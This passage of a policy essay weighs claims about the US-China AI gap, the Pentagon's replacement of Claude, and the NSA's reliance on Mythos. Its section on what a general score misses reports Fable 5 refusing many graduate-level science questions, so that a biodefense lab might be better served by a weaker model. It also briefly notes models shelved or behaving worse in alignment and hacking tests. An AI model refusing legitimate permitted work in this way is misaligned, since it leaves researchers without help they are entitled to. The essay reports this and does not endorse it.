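The claim soon became true. In September, Anthropic said that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, had hacking abilities in the same class as Mythos (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). Anthropic gains little commercially by praising a free rival, though the finding supports its warnings about open-weight models with weak safeguards. Z.ai had taken the risk seriously enough to hold back the weights for two weeks while it evaluated the model's safety with selected security partners (*GLM-5.3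 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

Better evidence came on December 8 from the UK AI Security Institute, which does not sell AI models. It found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at breaking into simulated corporate networks, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). Each successful attack cost about $42. Moonshot had reportedly limited the model's hacking ability, but the model refused none of the institute's tasks. An official would have been right to reject the June headline, but badly wrong to then plan on several years of American superiority in hacking.

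### Six to twelve months

Around the same time, people were guessing when China would build an equivalent of Mythos. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both Anthropic and the Chinese labs, said "Maybe Q1" when asked when China would reach the level of Fable, and a commentator on X suggested November or December 2026 (LatestLY). Counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, those guesses gave the United States about seven to twelve months. Neither Musk nor the commentator said how to measure whether China had caught up.

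Two better-placed speakers estimated the general American lead at six to nine months: David Sacks in June (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*) and Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra in July. Chhabra called the figure "kind of an average if you look at models" (Seth (2026), *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Sacks wanted fewer restrictions on American releases, while Anthropic wanted tighter export controls and action against distillation.

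It was reasonable to expect that no Chinese model would match Mythos Preview at hacking until between March and June 2027. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had been trailing the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, which made the expected lag 11 to 14 months. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October 2026, only six months after Mythos Preview and four after Mythos 5.

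Part of the surprise may come from what was tested. Epoch AI's benchmarks mostly measure exploit writing, and K3.1 Pro may still trail Mythos at that. The longer forecasts may also prove right for general ability, since the best Chinese model was five points below Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index on September 1. But for attacks on corporate networks, the gap was six months, half as long as anyone planning on a year had expected.

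Chhabra also said that the lead would have been "a year to 18 months" if Chinese companies had not copied American models through distillation, and that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week to stop them. But nobody can measure how large the lead would have been without distillation.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, argued that American models were "at least several months ahead" and described two possible futures. If Washington closes the loopholes in its export controls and stops distillation, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, with a growing lead. If it doesn't, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China may gain an overall advantage by putting its models to use faster. The policies the paper recommends would also hamper Anthropic's Chinese rivals.

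The argument depends on computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis predicting that Huawei's chips will provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese labs have stayed close to American ones by smuggling chips, renting American chips in foreign data centers, and copying American models. One objection is that shortages might push Chinese researchers to find more efficient methods. Anthropic replies that finding such methods also takes a great deal of computing power.

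These are conditional forecasts, which makes them hard to test. If China is close behind in 2028, Anthropic can say that Washington did too little, and if China is far behind, that the controls worked. The paper describes only two of the four combinations of policy and outcome:

| | Large American lead in 2028 | Small American lead in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington tightens controls | Anthropic's first scenario | Not described |
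| Washington does not | Not described | Anthropic's second scenario |

The two missing cases would count against the argument. China might stay close despite strict controls, or it might fall behind without them. Neither is absurd, and a reader who sees only the other two cases may conclude that export policy decides everything.

Some of the paper's smaller claims can already be checked. Its estimate of the current lead was cautious and fits what CAISI and Epoch AI found that spring. Its remark that Chinese labs seemed to be moving away from open source now looks wrong, because Z.ai and Moonshot have both published the weights of stronger models since then. In the first scenario, China needs until 2029 or 2030 to match a leap that American labs make in 2028. The paper compares that leap to Mythos Preview, which Chinese labs matched in at least one kind of hacking within six months. That pace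 looks much more like the second scenario, which Anthropic would expect while the loopholes remain open, but so would someone who thinks export controls can't do much.

### The White House on copied models

In a memorandum of April 23, 2026, the White House said that models made by unauthorized distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can appear comparable on "select benchmarks", which the passage does not name. The administration wanted support for measures against alleged theft by Chinese companies, but it also had reason to reassure Americans that the copies were inferior. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that the White House's claim had been true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently, citing the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1.

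The statement fit the results in July, when Kimi K3 nearly equaled Fable 5 at office work but could not produce any exploits of the most severe kind. It fit less well in December, when K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on the British tests. The White House could answer that Moonshot must have learned those skills some other way. But if it explains a Chinese model's weak results by calling the model a copy, and strong results by saying the model must be more than a copy, no test result could prove the statement wrong.

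### One gap, four policies

People cite a narrow American lead over China to argue for at least four policies. NSA officials want to get models sooner, Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg want to remove restrictions on releases, Anthropic wants tighter export controls, and people who fear the race itself want both countries to slow down. A wide lead could also support each of these policies.

| Policy | If the lead is narrow | If the lead is wide | What the size of the lead doesn't settle |
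|---|---|---|---|
| Faster government access | A delay could use it up | An unused lead is wasted | Whether agencies can put models to work quickly |
| Fewer restrictions | America has no time to spare | Rules could hurt the companies that built the lead | Whether the rules slow developers down |
| Tighter export controls | China is about to catch up | The controls are working | How much China depends on American chips |
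| Slowing together | Both sides are tempted to skip precautions | The leader can afford to wait | Whether China would slow down too |

President Trump has warned that America could fall behind China and has also claimed that it is ahead, and both claims gave him a reason not to restrict American companies. In August he worried that restrictions could mean "we come in second to China", according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. In September, amid calls for a slowdown, he insisted that America was leading China "and will continue to do so."

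Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the race with China has been used to argue for different policies over several years. Biden's officials cited the race as a reason to keep advanced chips out of China. Under Trump, Sacks and the chipmaker Nvidia have argued that America wins by getting the world to use its technology, even if that means selling China some chips. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, where it also asked for looser copyright rules on training data.

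The size of the gap rarely decides between these policies, so the choice depends mostly on the claims in the last column. Speakers tend to spend much less time on those claims than on the gap, perhaps because they are harder to put in one sentence.

### The critics of race rhetoric

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, has studied this language for years. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2017) proposed describing AI development in ways that encourage cooperation. Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2026) is about the story that China is racing to build superintelligence and use it to dominate the world permanently. He concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

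*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him calling it "plausible" that a leader in AI could at some point hold its advantage indefinitely. He disagrees about what China is trying to do. The worst mistake of the missile gap was also about intentions, because American analysts knew that the Soviet rocket worked but misjudged how many Moscow meant to build.

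A Transformer article that draws on its author's research with Ó hÉigeartaigh gives some of the evidence. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through industry and never mentions superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a national project to build AGI would require. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba do say they want to build AGI, but their companies have far less money for it than their American rivals.

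Computing power is better evidence of a secret government program than a published plan is. A government would be unlikely to announce such a program in a published plan, but a vast concentration of chips would be hard to hide.

Other critics look at who makes these claims. In 2017, according to New Yorker reporting cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded it was a sales pitch. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often appealed to national rivalry and that several senators then repeated the link between American values and lightly regulated AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led the United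 States to sacrifice domestic regulation. Critics also have financial backers, and Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded some of the groups that promoted export controls.

*The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, objects to the idea that AI competition has a single finish line and a single winner. Anthropic's 2028 paper agrees, preferring the term "ongoing contest". But the paper also calls the present a "potentially once-in-a-generation opportunity", which implies nearly as much urgency as a finish line would.

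Talk of a race can also help to create one. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

The critics are convincing about superintelligence, but their argument has little bearing on hacking. Chinese officials privately fear that America could turn Mythos against them, according to Bloomberg reporting in The Next Web. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, publicly named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). A lead in hacking tools can matter to both governments even if China doesn't want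 superintelligence. The criticism therefore weakens the case for an all-out race much more than the case for giving the NSA a model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities.

### What the agencies may know

Officials can reply that they have evidence outsiders lack, perhaps about unreleased Chinese models. The security expert Alex Stamos has no access to such evidence, but he thinks it "quite possible" that China privately has very good systems and calls it arrogant to assume otherwise.

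The history of the missile gap partly supports this reply. Secret photographs and a spy corrected the error, and a member of the public in early 1961 could not have known that the gap was imaginary. But the agencies had been wrong for more than three years before that, despite having secret evidence. The Air Force kept its own closely held list of suspected launch sites. When other agencies finally reviewed about 95 possible locations in 1960, they could confirm only one, the already known test range.

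Classified evidence therefore deserves more weight when an agency with a different interest has examined it and agrees. Officials can also separate what they have observed from what they infer without revealing a source. Kent did this in his 1961 draft, where he stated confidence about missile tests and doubt about deployment. An agency today could say whether it has observed a secret Chinese model in use or assumes that one exists.

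### Questions for a new claim

1. Which model is the speaker comparing with which, and at what task? "On par in cybersecurity" meant finding bugs in June and breaking into networks in December.
2. Is it a measurement, a forecast, or a forecast that depends on a policy? If it is a forecast, what result would prove it wrong, and by what date?
3. What has someone observed, and what have they inferred from it? If evidence is missing, would it be visible if the claim were true?
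4. What does the speaker gain, and has anyone with the opposite interest checked the claim?
5. Would the speaker want the same policy if the gap were twice as large, or half as large?
6. How soon could the claim become true, or stop being true, compared with the time the policy takes to work?

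## What a government loses when one company's model is missing

Measures of the AI gap between the United States and China compare each country's best models. An American agency that loses one company's model can switch to a substitute, so it doesn't drop to China's level. Its loss depends on how far the substitute is behind the missing model, how long it stays behind, and how much of the agency's work needs the capability the substitute lacks.

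The loss is roughly n × d × T, where n is the number of tasks a day that the missing model would get right and the substitute gets wrong, d is the average harm from each failure, and T is the number of days until the office has an equally good substitute. Suppose an office gives its model 1,000 tasks a day, and the substitute fails on 20 that the missing model would get right. If the office gets an equally good substitute after 130 days, it will have had 2,600 extra failures, compared with 160 if it gets one after eight days. An office that translates routine documents may have no extra failures in either case.

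### Five points for a week

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when it was released on November 9, 2026. The best model from any other company at the time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had 169. That five-point lead equals 4.3 months of progress at the long-run pace of 14 points a year, or 2.9 months at the faster 2026 pace of about 21 points a year.

The lead lasted at most eight days. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released by November 17, roughly tied Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. On Artificial Analysis's index, GPT-6.2 Astra was three points behind (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). The estimate of 4.3 months was wrong because it assumed that OpenAI would start from GPT-6 Astra and improve at the average pace, when the company already had a better model almost ready.

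The five-point difference was also uncertain. In a table of record scores, Epoch AI gives each model's score a margin of about three points either way. If the November scores were equally uncertain and their errors independent, the true difference could have been from one point to nine, or from less than a month to nearly eight months.

The same comparison at other dates suggests that a government without Anthropic's models usually lost little in general ability. The table draws on the record scores, Lee and, for October, Stewart. Scores from different rows aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI recalculates them.

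| Date in 2026 | Best Anthropic model | Best model from another company | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 27, the day of the ban | Below the record | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.2 | None |
| June 9 | Fable 5, 162.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | 0.8 points |
| After GPT-6 Astra's release | Fable 5.1, 164 | GPT-6 Astra, 166 | −2 points |
| October 23 | Opus 5.5, 169 | GPT-6 Astra, 169 | None |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2, 174 | GPT-6 Astra, 169 | 5 points |
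| November 17 | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | About none |

Between the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and that of Fable 5 in June 2026, an OpenAI model held the record for 283 of 306 days, a Google model for the other 23, and an Anthropic model for none. By this measure, the Pentagon lost less by breaking with Anthropic than it would have by breaking with Google or, especially, OpenAI.

The table shows which models existed, but an agency can use only the ones on its own networks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announces the new models for the company's commercial products and API, which a classified network with no internet connection can't reach. Suppose an agency can install a new Claude model in a week but needs six months to clear its first model from OpenAI. If it then loses Claude, it will be behind for about six months, even if the two companies' models are equally good.

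### What a general score misses

Models that tie on the index can still differ greatly in one kind of work. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it by three in software engineering, 164 to 167. An agency that mostly wanted help with code would have lost something by switching to OpenAI, despite GPT-6 Astra's higher overall score. The weakness seems to have persisted. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, but called it bad at software engineering and described Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive. The benchmark leaves out government work because the researchers chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most.

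A model's refusals can matter more than its ability. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 came second on a set of graduate-level science questions, scoring 93%, when the company Vals AI had an older Claude model answer any question Fable refused. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, Fable scored 56% and fell to 94th place, though its overall score on the company's index barely moved, from 75.14% to 74.92%. A government biodefense laboratory with the ordinary version of Fable 5 might have been better off with a weaker model that answered its questions. For that laboratory, it matters most whether the company supplies or withholds the version with fewer refusals.

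Small differences between top models also matter less when people have to check the work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models real tasks from their own workplace, such as designing graphics and drafting short reports. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65%, and no model reliably met the researchers' standard for employees. Hong repeated the exercise with newer models in November, and Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet the standard either. An analyst who has to correct either model's report loses little by switching between them. Switching to an open-weight model loses more, because those models struggled even with well-defined tasks.

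The index also doesn't measure speed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said military users found xAI's Grok much faster than ChatGPT and Claude. Someone with two minutes to assess a threat might reasonably prefer a quick answer from a slightly weaker model.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is the best real test of what a government loses, because Claude was the Pentagon's main AI model on classified networks. Claude was also part of Maven, the intelligence and targeting system that Palantir runs. In early March, within days of the supply-chain designation, the department began testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to see which ones 25 "power users" preferred. Those tests continued through the spring, according to Bloomberg reporting in Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In April, Stone's *Pentagon’s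 ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026) reported that generals and commanders had also begun calling small defense AI companies.

On September 10, Michael told reporters that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". If that means at least two months, Palantir switched models in under five months, during a war with Iran. About 90% of the department's classified AI work had moved by then.

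The department missed its original target of the end of August. The BBC reported on October 5 that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. According to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), the BBC story put the delay at about two months and attributed it to Claude's presence in several systems. *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) puts the delay at "more than a month," which fits the dates better, since October 5 is only five weeks after the end of August. The replacement took a little over seven months from the order to the finish.

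Officials say the change did no harm. According to Vincent, Michael said it had "been great" and that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked them "a lot better than Anthropic". Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

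Both men had an interest in saying so. Michael had led the break with Anthropic, and Palantir was unlikely to tell a customer that its flagship product had got worse. Michael was also comparing newer versions of ChatGPT with the version of Claude that users remembered, which may have been months older. His claim is believable, but it doesn't show that users would have preferred ChatGPT to the newest Claude. Neither he nor Sankar offered a measurement, such as how long analysts took to finish a task before and after the switch.

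Still, nobody has publicly identified an operation that suffered, though a failure could be classified. Anthropic had a strong motive to point to one, but it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. OpenAI's best public model scored at least as high on the ECI as Anthropic's when the Pentagon began to switch, which gives the officials some independent support.

The most visible loss is the staff time spent switching models. Engineers at Palantir and elsewhere had to reconnect their software to other models, and security staff had to clear those models. The Pentagon has not published what this cost. Some of that time may have been well spent anyway. Michael called it a mistake, regardless of the dispute, that the department had been "solely reliant on one model", since any supplier can fall behind. With several suppliers, the department should need much less time to handle the next break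 with one of them.

The Pentagon also had time to replace Claude, which a government may not have when a company withholds a model. Trump's order allowed six months for the phase-out, so the department could keep using Claude until each replacement was ready. If Anthropic had been able to cut off access on February 27, the classified networks would have had no comparable model that day. The Pentagon apparently lost little by replacing Claude, but that is weak evidence of what a government would lose in a sudden cut-off. It is more relevant to cases where a company declines to renew a contract or won't sell its next model.

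### The NSA and Mythos

According to Sanger and colleagues, senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Anthropic's Mythos. The officials succeeded in keeping the model while the rest of the Defense Department was removing Claude. Defense and intelligence agencies had already spent billions on AI, including tests of whether hostile AI systems could crack nuclear codes, but they had planned little of that work with a model like Mythos in mind.

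A recently departed official said that shutting down the use of Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament." The official was talking about the government's own ban, and Anthropic was willing to supply the NSA. People who think companies should never withhold such models can fairly cite the remark as evidence that Mythos was valuable, but it isn't evidence that a company's decision had harmed the agency.

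"Disarmament" also overstates the loss, because the NSA would probably still have had other capable models. On the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview scores 165 and GPT-5.5, released later the same month, scores 162. By October, GPT-6 Astra had reached 171, level with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and well above Mythos Preview. Stewart warns that some of these scores come from only a few tests. But if they are roughly right, another American company had a model nearly as good within weeks and a better one within about six months.

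The NSA may not have been free to use GPT-5.5. OpenAI's February contract with the Pentagon excluded the NSA unless the two sides signed a new agreement. Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, has not said which models it uses, according to Defense One. If the agency had no access to OpenAI's models in April, its substitute would have been weaker than GPT-5.5, which would make the departed official's alarm easier to understand.

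A better argument for the NSA's position is that two models can be more useful than one even if their scores are equal. Suppose one model finds 60% of the flaws in a piece of software and another finds 55%. If the second finds only flaws that the first also finds, losing the first reduces the share found from 60% to 55%. If their findings are independent, together they find 82%, because they both miss 0.40 × 0.45, or 18%. Losing the first then reduces the share found from 82% to 55%. Real models probably fall between these two cases, since companies train them on much of the same data. Having a second model matters more to a team defending a network, which wants to find every flaw it can, than to an analyst who needs only one good summary of a report.

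A missing model is therefore most likely to hurt hacking and network defense, and the loss could last until all the leading companies' models can find the same flaws. A substitute can also behave worse. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra behaved worse than Mythos 5.1.

Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 for a while in June, during the dispute over export controls, but nobody has reported what the agency missed without it. The public case that the NSA depends on Mythos therefore rests on officials' statements. Those officials know far more about the work than outsiders do, but they were also arguing to keep a tool they liked.

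### Delays inside the government

An agency can also go without a model because it has not approved or installed it. This can take months even when the company accepts the Pentagon's terms. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its unclassified platform, with Google's Gemini and said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful uses" clause in February. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that staff got ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, nearly nine months after the announcement and more than six after OpenAI accepted the clause. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that "months of security testing" preceded the launch.

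Until that day, up to three million people had only Gemini on the platform. Michael gave Gemini as his example of a model that might fail to keep up with the frontier, and Google's new model in early September scored 157 on the ECI, at least five points below the best American models. The Pentagon thus accepted a larger shortfall for its office staff, probably for months, than losing Fable 5.2 would have caused in November. This may not have mattered much, because Gemini can help staff with travel forms and policy documents.

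The table compares waits that began inside the government or its contractors with waits that began when a company or an official decided to hold a model back.

| Model and user | Reason for the wait | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, the public | White House request | 13 days |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, all customers | Export-control order | 19 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, everyone | OpenAI shelved it over alignment tests | Up to seven weeks, until GPT-6.2 Astra |
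| A version of Gemini, the Pentagon | Integration, with the supplier already in place | 4 days |
| GPT-5.6, federal customers | Reached them after the public, through a cleared service | Three to seven weeks more |
| ChatGPT, GenAI.mil | Security testing and approval | Nearly nine months |
| GPT-4, Top Secret cloud | Building a version cut off from the internet | 18 months |

GPT-5.6 is the clearest case because it went through both kinds of delay. Federal customers couldn't get it through OpenAI's government service until August, so they waited longer after the public release than the public had waited for that release.

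Hegseth's January strategy set a target of deploying models within 30 days of public release, which Gemini easily met. GPT-5.6 might have narrowly met it for federal customers if it arrived in the first week of August, though a service for federal customers is not a military network. ChatGPT's nine months are harder to judge against the target, because that is how long the Pentagon took to add a supplier, and the model that arrived in August may have been quite new.

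The difference between four days and nine months suggests that most of the delay comes from adding a supplier. Once a company's service is cleared and connected to the network, staff can get its next model quickly. A government that wants protection against withholding should therefore clear several companies in advance. That requires money and testing time, but it would help whether the next interruption came from a company's refusal, an official's order or a technical failure.

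Getting a model onto the network is also only part of adoption. ChatGPT arrived with basic tools for chatting and handling files, and the Pentagon promised more features "over time". An official told Vincent in September that staff could not build agents on GenAI.mil, although a Navy photograph from July shows the platform's task force training sailors in Hawaii to build them. Perhaps only some users had the feature. Staff also have to learn to use AI well, and a supplier cannot teach them that by providing a newer model. Another official considers this "a different skill", and so now refuses to see any work that staff have not run through AI at least once.

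These delays don't excuse withholding a model, because an agency that already waits six months for approval is worse off if a company adds another month. But the two delays can overlap. If a developer holds a finished model for a month while the agency's security staff test it, the agency loses no time. It loses the whole month only if the staff can't begin testing until the public release.

### Does China's military get new models sooner?

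Chinese law supports the claim that the state can call on the country's AI companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Communist Party has also pushed civilian technology companies to work for the People's Liberation Army (PLA) under a policy called military-civil fusion. A Chinese lab that refused the PLA's terms could hardly expect the kind of court victory that Anthropic won in California.

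The PLA doesn't need these powers to get many models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have published the weights of strong models, so an army unit can copy one onto a closed network soon after its release. American agencies could technically copy these models too, but the weights of the best American models are unpublished, so an agency that wants one of those has to deal with a supplier.

Procurement records show that the PLA is interested in Chinese AI models. A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the records of the PLA and of organizations tied to China's defense industry. Reuters later found about a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The official's count covers many more organizations, which may explain most of the difference. A tender shows what a unit wants to buy,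 but not whether anyone delivered a working system or whether soldiers use it.

In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek and could drive itself at 50 kilometers an hour, though Norinco was advertising a product. In March a PLA hospital said it had approved a version of DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January. If the hospital began using it promptly, the model went from release to use in about two months, faster than ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil but slower than the quickest Gemini update. However, a hospital is an easy place to start using a model.

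Other evidence suggests that China's military is slower to adopt new models. In 2024, researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and other institutions described a military chatbot they had built on an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight American model. If Chinese labs had been giving the military their best models as soon as they finished them, these researchers would have had little reason to use an old foreign one. But they may have lacked access that other units had.

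*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 59 Chinese-language journal articles on the military use of AI. Their authors worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and the difficulty of testing AI systems well enough to trust them. American officers share these worries. A government that can command a company still has to clean up its military units' data and train their officers, and an army that punishes mistakes harshly may be slow to rely on error-prone tools.

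China probably has an advantage in obtaining its own companies' models, because they cannot refuse and the weights are often free. But the evidence on China is older and thinner than the evidence on the United States, and none of it shows how quickly a PLA intelligence unit gets a new model into daily use, so it is unknown whether China also puts models to work sooner. No public evidence shows that Chinese labs routinely give the PLA unreleased models, although the labs would be unlikely to announce it if they did.

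Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, about 4.4 months after the first American model that could match it. A PLA unit that took two months to install K3, as the hospital did, would have started using it roughly 6.4 months after that American model came out. An American office that met Hegseth's 30-day target would have had an equally good model more than five months before the PLA unit. The office would have fallen behind only if its wait had exceeded 6.4 months, as the 18-month wait for GPT-4 did.
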